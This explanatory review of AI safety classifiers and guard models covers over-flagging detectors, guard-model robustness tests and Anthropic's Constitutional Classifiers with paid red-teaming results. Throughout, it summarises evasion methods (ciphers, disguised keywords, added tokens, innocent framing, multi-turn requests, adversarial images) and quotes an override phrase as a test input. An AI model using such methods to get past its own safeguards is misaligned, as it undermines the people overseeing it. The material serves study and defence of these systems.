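NotInject's prompts are artificial, and Li and Liu acknowledge that they may not capture the variety of real harmless prompts. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) gathered 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote another 600. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, InjecGuard's base model, to detect attacks. On a standard test set, the fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless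 prompts, but it flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of those written for the benchmark. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not predict how much ordinary traffic the model would block.

They then tried the usual remedy and added 419 harmless training examples full of security language.

| Test prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
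| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

The added examples almost eliminated errors on prompts that resembled them, but made no measurable difference on the public ones. A smaller model, DistilBERT, showed a similar pattern. Its error rate on the public prompts fell from 46% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference either. Contrasting examples mainly correct a classifier's treatment of similar texts, so a developer who tests the correction on more text from the same source will overestimate its effect.

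Part of the remaining error came from the form of the prompts. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained explicit instructions, such as a request to act as a character, but 25% of the others. A prompt's source had a smaller, separate effect. Shire and Kim could directly inspect the word weights in a simpler word-counting detector. "Disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" had large weights, and the detector gave an attack probability of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

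Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Even with the threshold that minimized false positives while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher, the DeBERTa detector's false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23%. In one training run, about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts scored above 0.9, as high as real attacks. Temperature scaling, the adjustment that Raina and colleagues used, made the predicted probabilities more accurate but did not change any classification at a threshold of 0.5.

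Shire and Kim did not test training on examples from the same kinds of sources as the public prompts. That approach might work better, since OpenAI earlier found that labelled real traffic improved its classifier far more than synthetic text did. An operator could collect such examples by having annotators review a random sample of blocked prompts. This would apply active learning to false positives, which are easier to find than rare harms because they are all among the prompts the detector has flagged.

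## Guard models on unseen and altered prompts (2023 to 2026)

Guard models are built on much larger language models than the BERT-style classifiers in the earlier experiments. The text used to train those language models covers far more words, spellings and subjects than any collection of labelled harmful text, so a word that never occurs in the safety data may still have appeared in a guard model's earlier training. Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 show that this broader training helps less than one might expect.

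### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Developers fine-tune guard models on prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, and Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) later released their own. The guard model receives a written list of forbidden categories together with the text to be judged. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe", usually followed by a category. An operator who can see the model's probabilities for those two words can turn them into a score:

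log-odds of harm = ln(P("unsafe") / P("safe"))

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared guard models by their verdicts alone because they saw no clear evidence that the models' harm probabilities are calibrated. With calibrated probabilities, 80% of the texts scored at 80% would be harmful.

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) found that the Llama Guard series made up 87% of all guard model downloads up to February 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They also report that most available guard models were trained on data derived from a single public collection of conversations, HH-RLHF. A kind of text missing from that collection is therefore likely to be new to many guard models.

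### Misspellings, disguised words and ciphers

Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guard models, and a general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, under two moderation prompts. They used 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and altered both sets with typing errors, disguised keywords (for example, with the vowels removed), ciphers, and indirect wording they wrote by hand. They also applied several published attacks that add text to a prompt.

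Each keyword contained one typing error. There were five kinds of error, such as a missing letter or two swapped letters. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each guard model missed. The middle column averages this share over the five kinds. The last column counts a prompt as missed if the model missed it with any of the five.

| Guard model | No errors | Average of five kinds of error | Most effective kind for each prompt |
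|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 20% | 44% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 25% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 26% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 39% | 48% |

The middle column is closer to accidental typing errors, and the last is closer to someone trying repeatedly until a prompt gets through. Five attempts roughly doubled the miss rate of most of these models. With only 100 prompts, the figures are imprecise, and the true value behind Llama Guard 3 8B's 20% could be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The harmful prompts in the test were blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez expect guard models to do worse on subtler ones.

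Disguised keywords had a similar effect. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 30% of harmful prompts when the most effective disguise was chosen for each.

The Granite Guardian models missed hardly any harmful prompts with typing errors or disguised keywords, but they also often flagged harmless prompts once these were altered in the same ways. The other guard models did not become more likely to flag harmless prompts with typing errors. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that Granite Guardian had learned to treat disguised words as a sign of harm, whatever the prompt was about. Similarly, a spam filter that gives every unknown word a spam probability of 0.7 catches more disguised spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Few people disguise words in innocent requests, but many make typing errors, so the people wrongly blocked would mainly be careless typists and those writing in a second language.

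Ciphers reliably got past every guard model. The results on harmless prompts suggested that the guard models could not read the enciphered text, although many general-purpose models can. This error comes from a lack of capability rather than scarce evidence, so neither smoothing nor a change of threshold would correct it. The error matters only when the protected model can decode the cipher.

Attacks that added a single token, chosen to mislead the guard model, succeeded 44.5% of the time on average. A guard model that classifies a request correctly can therefore change its classification when an unrelated token is added.

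Training can close some of these gaps. *DecipherGuard* (2025) altered 1,879 unsafe prompts in ten ways to make 18,790 test prompts, and reports that its own system blocked 94% of them, far more than three existing systems did. This measure excludes harmless prompts, so by itself it can't show whether a system recognizes harmful content in disguised text or, like Granite Guardian, tends to flag disguised text regardless of its content.

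### Public benchmark prompts and new ones

A guard model may also do well on a test because it was trained on the test's prompts or very similar ones, a problem called benchmark contamination. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of it by giving ten open guard models 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. The study excluded commercial services, including OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's classifiers, because their terms restrict such testing.

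Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young takes this gap as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because benchmark prompts were in the training data.

However, the public set also had a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A program that flagged nothing would therefore be 31 points less accurate on the new prompts, even though it had learned nothing from a benchmark.

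The two effects can be separated using Young's totals. Qwen3Guard judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Ten of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones (29% to 36%), depending on how many of the harmless ones it judged correctly. The table gives the same calculation for six of the models. Its last column covers all 510 harmless prompts and includes replies that contained no usable verdict.

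| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new | Harmless prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% → 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 85% → 47% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66% → 28% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 61% → 51% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56% → 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
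| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% → 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains the whole drop. Qwen3Guard's recall, by contrast, fell by at least 53 points. Young names Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the model that generalises best because its accuracy fell least. Its accuracy had little room to fall, however, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

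Contamination is a plausible reason the stronger models missed so many of the new prompts, since many of the public jailbreaks had been circulating since 2022 or 2023 and the model with the best public score fell furthest. But the new prompts were also written differently. Most public prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the collections, ask for something harmful outright, and the ten guard models missed 8% to 24% of them, depending on the category. Most of the new prompts place the request in a professional setting, and the models missed 87% of those framed as corporate business and 74% of those framed as research.

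Some of the new prompts are also barely harmful. One is a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Another is from a customer who wants a late refund because of a death in the family. A group of "boundary cases", which the guard models were supposed to flag, includes the question of which household chemicals should never be mixed. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the same standard. A guard model that follows its own developer's policy could reasonably allow all three prompts.

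Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination. A cleaner test would reword the public prompts while keeping them equally explicit. If recall also fell on those, the likely cause would be memorised wording; otherwise, the new prompts were harder or their labels stricter. The 33.8% figure shows that Qwen3Guard rarely flags requests in professional language, but it is a poor estimate of how much new harmful traffic the model would miss.

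In a smaller experiment in the same study, Young ran five of the models with seven different templates for the instructions around a prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by about one percentage point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 49% to 69%. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five but also lost the most accuracy on new prompts, which counts against Young's suggestion that this kind of stability may indicate how well a model generalises.

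Two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its replies and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%, according to an automatic check for long, conversational replies. Users normally don't see a guard model's output, so the danger depends on how the surrounding software handles it. If the software blocks a prompt only when it finds the word "unsafe", it will let the prompt through when the reply contains no verdict.

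### Harmless documents that change the verdict

A guard model's verdict can also change when nobody is trying to change it. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects three versions of Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, that were instructed to act as guards. Each model judged 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia.

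The passages contained nothing harmful, but they changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across models. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. Nine in ten of those changes were from correct to wrong, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points.

She and her colleagues then repeated the test on 54,179 answers from eight language models. They kept each answer the same and changed only whether the question shown with it included the passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and judged that 64% were for the worse. A model's stability on questions was a poor predictor of its stability on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model on questions and the least stable on answers, while Llama Guard 4 was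 the least stable Llama Guard model on questions and the most stable on answers.

A single passage caused most of the changes in verdict, and going from one to ten added few more. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though usually fewer than related ones did. The cause therefore seems to be mainly a prompt format that was rare in the guard models' training data, rather than the prompt's length or subject. Verdicts on harmless questions were unstable too, so the effect is not limited to missed harmful content. Telling the models to expect retrieved documents, or letting the GPT-oss models reason for longer, helped only slightly.

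An operator can avoid much of the problem for questions by running the guard model on the user's words before the system adds any documents. But then the documents go unchecked, and attackers using indirect prompt injection hide their instructions there.

### Harms outside the usual categories

Most safety benchmarks focus on violence, hate, weapons and similar subjects. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 real policies from eight fields, including finance, law, education and programming, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. They used language models with weak safeguards to write texts that broke each rule, then had those texts rewritten into harmless ones on the same subject. This produced more than 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful. They tested 19 guard models and services, and the table shows recall for seven.

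| Guard model or service | Messaging and posting platforms | Finance | Law | Programming | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o instructed to act as a guard | 78% | 76% | 56% | 33% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 66% | 29% | 76% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 28% | 53% | 33% | 37% | 80% |
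| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 15% | 9% | 5% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2% |

The lowest figures may reflect the services' narrow scope rather than poor performance within it. Microsoft and OpenAI built theirs for a short list of harms such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and neither list includes forged legal documents or insecure code. A bank or law firm that relied on these services alone would still have almost no protection against the harms specific to its field.

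Recall also varied within a field. On rules taken from Instagram, the average F1 score across all 19 was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for people misrepresenting their identity. New versions can widen coverage. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average F1 score on Instagram's 23 categories rose from 0.29 to 0.61, and the score on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. The score on hate speech fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth, so adding new categories may have slightly reduced accuracy on an old one.

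Llama Guard 3 1B catches more harmful text than the 8B version because it flags more text overall. An operator could also make the 8B model catch more by lowering its threshold. Kang and colleagues conclude that small guard models can match or beat larger ones, partly because the 1B model had a higher average F1 score (0.49 against 0.42), and Young reached a similar conclusion about the same pair. F1 is misleading here because a classifier can score well without telling harmful text from harmless. On data that are half harmful, a program that flags everything scores 0.67, and one that flags half the texts at random scores 0.5. The 1B model's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 50% in nearly every field, no better than flagging at random. In Young's test, it wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the 8B model.

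The same caution applies to the conservative bias that Kang and colleagues describe. On social media texts, the 19 models averaged 70% precision and 48% recall, which the researchers interpreted as a preference for missing harm over raising false alarms. On balanced data, those averages correspond to flagging roughly 20% of the harmless texts. The rate on ordinary traffic would be lower, because these harmless texts were deliberately close to harmful ones, but on difficult material the models had low recall without keeping false positives rare.

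Guard models generally did better on conversations than on single messages. In programming, 12 of 14 had higher F1 scores on conversations, and in cybersecurity 13 of 14 did. She et al. found that added text made verdicts worse, but the text they added was unrelated to the user's intentions. A longer conversation gives more evidence of those intentions.

Kang and colleagues also attacked the five strongest guard models by adding text to harmful examples that all five had caught, and refined the additions using the models' responses. WildGuard then missed 20% of the examples, compared with 65% for GPT-4o, 68% for NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive, 78% for MD-Judge 2 and 93% for Granite Guardian 5B. Other versions of Granite Guardian had been the most robust to misspelling in Bassani and Sanchez's test, so resistance to one kind of alteration is weak evidence of resistance to another. The attacks succeeded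 less often on practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits outright than on less strictly regulated ones, perhaps because prohibited practices are easier to recognise.

### Languages with little training data

When a language is scarce in the safety data, nearly every word in it is a rare feature. Young, summarising earlier work, writes that guard models do consistently worse on text in other languages than on English. Young also cites a comparison of ten languages, which found that language models were safer on ordinary questions in widely used languages but easier to attack in them. The large evaluations add little evidence on this, because Young used only English prompts, She and colleagues added passages only from the English Wikipedia, and Kang and colleagues note that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

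Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, included Bengali in their tests of a small, fast prompt filter. They paraphrased 315 harmful Bengali questions into 800 test prompts. All the Bengali prompts were harmful, and the harmless prompts came from an English collection, so a filter that flagged every Bengali text, even harmless ones, would have had perfect recall on this part of the test. This shortcut is more likely because the model that turns prompts into vectors for the filter was designed for English. Bassani and Sanchez avoided the same problem in their test of misspellings by altering harmless prompts too. A test of a scarce language likewise needs harmless texts in that language.

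### One threshold for every kind of input

A guard model may catch all of one kind of harmful input and none of another, which a single recall figure doesn't show. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guards that work on encrypted prompts, Llama Guard let through an average of 38.7% of attacks across six families. It let through 3% of attacks that add noise to a prompt and at least 98.5% of those that spread a request over a whole conversation. Few of the conversations that got through did harm, because the protected model refused most of them itself. These multi-turn attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time without Llama Guard and 16.2% with it.

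Reflex-Guard shows how the choice of threshold can produce such a gap. It turns each prompt into a vector of 384 numbers, which an ordinary classifier converts into a probability of harm. The default threshold is 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues tested the highest-recall version on three families of attack.

| Kind of attack | Prompts | Average score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
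| Harmful request with added noise | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
| Encoded request, which the system first decodes | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request inside an innocent-looking frame | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

At the default threshold, the system caught 160 of the 220 prompts, or 73%, but that average isn't representative of any of the three families. If the third family made up 2% of harmful traffic, missing all of it would lower overall recall by at most two percentage points. An operator might never notice, yet anyone who found that family could use it to get past the system every time.

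Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 of the missed prompts. Ahmed and colleagues report no false positives at that threshold among 2,000 harmless prompts, whose highest score was 0.027. Even if that count is right, zero out of 2,000 is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 0.2%.

The paper's other figures make the claim of no false positives at a threshold of 0.03 hard to accept. At 0.25, the same classifier had a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 95.9%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless prompts. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so a classifier that flags 5% of a set at 0.25 must flag at least 5% of it at 0.03. The two results may come from different sets of harmless prompts, in which case the false positive rate at 0.03 depends heavily on which prompts are used. According to the paper, most of the missed attacks scored between 0.019 and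 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would not catch them, and their scores would fall within the range of the harmless prompts' scores.

The missed prompts were also similar to each other and their scores varied little, so 60 of them provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests would. Ahmed and colleagues chose the new threshold after seeing these prompts' scores, and prompts with a differently worded frame might score below 0.03 as well.

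They suggest using the lower threshold only when a prompt looks like that kind of attack, for instance because it mentions research or education. This would spare most users, but students and researchers would face the strictest threshold because their honest requests contain the same phrases. A detector that has learned to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack has the same problem. To measure how often the rule flags honest requests, a tester would need to include harmless prompts with academic framing and report their false positive rate separately.

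### Harmless inputs altered to trigger a block

An attacker can also aim for false positives, so that a service turns away ordinary users. Schulz and Yeung (2025) report in *EchoGram* that strings unevenly represented in guard models' training data can flip verdicts from harmful to harmless and the reverse.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured induced false positives in four guard models that read images together with text. They altered harmless photographs in ways meant to be invisible to people. Someone could spread such pictures online, and users who later uploaded them with an innocent question could be blocked. The researchers therefore tested the pictures with realistic questions that they had not used to prepare them.

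The guard models blocked at most 0.4% of these requests before the changes and 76% to 86% afterwards, depending on the model. In a further test, two of the models flagged about 77% to 81% of the pictures under a category the researchers had chosen in advance, such as violent crime. Wrongly flagging a picture this way could do more damage than a refusal if a service suspends accounts over serious violations.

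These rates assume the attacker has a copy of the guard model's weights, as anyone can for an open model. Pictures prepared against one guard model caused the other three to block only 0.7% to 3.7% of requests, so a service with a private guard model was much less exposed to this attack. Common image processing gave limited protection. With smaller changes to the pictures, Llama Guard 3 Vision blocked 78% of requests. Compressing the pictures first lowered that to 71%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61%.

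## Classifiers trained from written rules and tested by paid red-teamers (2025 and 2026)

Most open guard models were trained on data derived from one public collection of conversations. Anthropic instead trained its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model generated from written rules about what to block and allow. The company then paid outsiders to look for ways past the classifiers (red-teaming) and published how often they succeeded. The classifiers cover only information that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

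### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic calls these rules a constitution, and Sharma and colleagues published the one they used for chemical weapons. Its section on harmful content is short and covers acquiring, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The section on harmless content is far longer. It lists everyday chemistry, such as medicines, cooking and school experiments, as well as crimes that don't involve chemistry, which this classifier should not flag. It also lists harmless subjects that share words with the rules on harmful content, such as concentration at work or software release systems. Like OpenAI's contrasting templates, these examples make the classifier less likely to rely on single words.

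Turning the rules into a working classifier takes five steps.

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes prompts for every category in the rules, then writes answers to those prompts. A filter, also a language model, removes any refusals.
2. A program multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It can combine several of these changes.
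3. The team adds a fixed pool of harmless prompts and answers from contractors.
4. The team fine-tunes one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers while the protected model is still writing them.
5. The team sets a threshold for each classifier.

In the last step, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single-message conversations and add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it could add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate.

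These limits explain why the harmless rules also improve security. A classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry texts needs a high threshold to stay within the limits, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. Adding data generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data included the contractors' harmless texts either way.

The output classifier has to judge unfinished answers, although its training labels apply to whole ones. The system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so what matters is the highest score so far. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because only one token per answer then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore introduced it gradually:

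*p*(harm after *t* tokens) = (1 − *ω*) × *p*ₜ + *ω* × max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives at token *t*, and *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Stopping at the first high score raises the risk of false alarms, since a harmless answer of 600 tokens has 600 chances to trigger one. The stop can also come too late. In a test on 10,000 attacks, 117 answers already contained harmful information when the system cut them off.

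### Why generated examples help with rare harms, and where they fall short

Requests for help with chemical weapons are probably even rarer in real traffic than the hateful threats OpenAI's annotators were looking for. A language model can write thousands of examples for any rule, however rare the real cases are, which removes much of the error that comes from small samples. When a new danger appears, the team can add a rule and generate new data without first collecting real cases.

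Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques kept out of the training data. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The result may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds using a larger set of attacks that included these attempts. Robustness generally improved with more training data and with more kinds of alteration.

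Generated data help less with the problem of unrepresentative examples. They cover the subjects the rule writers thought of, in the generating model's typical phrasing, and generating more of them repeats the same gaps. Shire and Kim saw this on a small scale when their added examples helped only with similar prompts. The held-out attacks only partly test for this problem, because the same team assembled the attacks and the training data. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the 2026 system, suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

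Labels can also be wrong, because each one comes from the rule used to generate the text, and nobody checks it by reading the text. OpenAI's classifier got worse when its developers added large amounts of this unchecked data. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with attacks that a language model invented. The supposedly harmless ones were so close to the harmful rules that they made the training data noisier, and the team did not use any of the invented attacks to train its later classifiers.

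### Two months of paid attacks, and a public trial

For the first test, Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten dangerous questions and a description of the system, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single attack that made the system answer all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

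A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. Participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

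The grades are an imperfect measure of danger. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited the checklist, either by rewording questions until they were nearly innocent or by eliciting very long answers that happened to match many items. The grades may therefore overstate how useful these answers were. But participants had no reason to seek more than half the full detail, because that was enough to be paid. One report's apparent complete success came from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

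The main weakness of the result is that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for any company to deploy it. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Fewer of the participants' earlier prompts succeeded against the improved version, but the participants had not designed those prompts to defeat it.

Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. Its post that month reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another a borderline case. The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was detailed enough.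 Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have responded to the first successes.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the bounty programme aimed at a single universal jailbreak. He would have counted an attack that worked on some of the questions as evidence of a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' case for their target rests on the idea that making a weapon takes many steps, all of which have to succeed. In their illustrative model, a non-expert completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They take their best participant's record to mean that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half for the rest, so the average chance per step is

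0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of success falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002% for a process of 50 steps, but only from 77% to 27% for a process of five, so the argument is much stronger for long processes. The argument also assumes that steps are independent and that a failed step ends the attempt, while a real attacker could ask again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications.

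### The cost in refusals and computing

A third system, built on smaller language models and limited to chemical weapons, produced the figures that made the method look practical. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes in its post that the rise was not statistically significant, but that is no reason to treat it as zero, because a classifier can only add refusals. If Claude's own refusals were the same with and without the classifiers, a count of 19 is compatible with a true rise of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

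Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on Anthropic's prices and the average length of real conversations, about 19,300 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer, so prompts made up 97% of the text the two classifiers processed. They assumed that the output classifier checks each finished answer once, which is simpler than the token-by-token checking the system was designed for.

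### Ordinary chemistry and expert chemistry

An average over all traffic hides what happens to chemists. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on harmless chemistry questions of different kinds.

| Harmless chemistry questions | Wrongly blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a collection of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of 3.6% that Claude refused itself |
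| GPQA, graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

Real users' chemistry conversations were about nine times as likely to be blocked as conversations in general. About a quarter of the expert questions from GPQA were blocked, 17 times the rate for the exam questions. GPQA's questions are deliberately difficult, so this rate does not predict how often a working chemist would be blocked.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to small classifiers not understanding expert chemistry well enough to tell a dangerous question from a technical one. They compared classifiers of different sizes, with thresholds set so that all were equally robust. The larger ones generally made fewer false positives on both sets of exam questions, which supports this explanation. However, the comparison held robustness at 20%, so it doesn't show how much a larger model would reduce false positives in a classifier that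 has to stop nearly all attacks.

Unrepresentative training data could also explain part of the gap. The harmless rules mention high-school laboratories, fireworks and the chemistry of soap, but little that a graduate student would ask about. In early experiments, the team reduced false positives by finding harmless subjects that a classifier blocked too often, adding rules for them and retraining. Adding expert chemistry to the harmless rules without enlarging the classifier would help separate the two causes. The problem persists in newer models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives.

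### Judging the answer in the context of the question

In the first system, neither classifier saw the prompt and the answer together, and the next system addressed that gap. Attacks that exploit the gap also reduce the model's abilities. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of expert science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between those two figures worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that other attacks could do less damage to the model's abilities.

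Their exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone. As the protected model writes its answer, the classifier rereads the growing text in batches of tokens, together with the prompt. The system stores its processing of the prompt so it doesn't repeat that work for each batch. The classifier needed no special training because the team found that an ordinary input classifier worked well when it was also given the answer.

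The exchange classifier costs more than the older pair because a larger language model now reads the answers as well as the prompts.

### A cheap first stage that escalates

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade. A smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse.

The first stage of the two-stage system can have many false positives because its flags don't reach the user. It escalated about 100,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage. If it had blocked those exchanges instead, it would have refused all of them, whereas the full system refused about 360 per million.

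The saving follows from the sizes of the two classifiers. If reading an exchange with the larger one costs 1, the smaller one costs about 1/3, and the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have achieved a threefold reduction on its own, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8. The first stage accounts for 77% of the two-stage system's compute, so making that stage more efficient saves more than escalating less often.

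This design adds a second way to miss an attack, because the system blocks a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. A prompt that the small classifier passes never reaches the large one. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, but that is little evidence that it will flag attacks unlike those.

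In the final version, an activation probe replaces the small classifier and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computing required.

### Comparing four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare their three new designs with their own version of the 2025 system. The table lists the rate of serious vulnerabilities and adds 95% intervals calculated from their counts.

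| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
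| Final system | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute, but its refusal rate fell much less than Anthropic announced. It refused 0.05% of exchanges, about 32% less than the 0.073% refused by the older design in the table. Anthropic's summary reports a fall of 87% because it starts from 0.38%, a figure that comes from the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers and a sample of 5,000 conversations.

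Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 380 and 360 per million. The final system's main advantage over them is that it needs less compute. These comparisons are rough because the four systems protected different models, which may attract different users and questions. The older design ran with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two with Claude Opus 4, and the final one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final system's rate also comes from a month in which it scored live traffic without blocking anything, although the paper's appendix says the refusal rates come from each system's first week in deployment.

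Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it as a flag rate, which includes any real attacks. The false positive rate should therefore be slightly lower. Neither figure shows how the refusals are distributed, and the paper does not repeat the 2025 test on expert chemistry.

### How much one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can show

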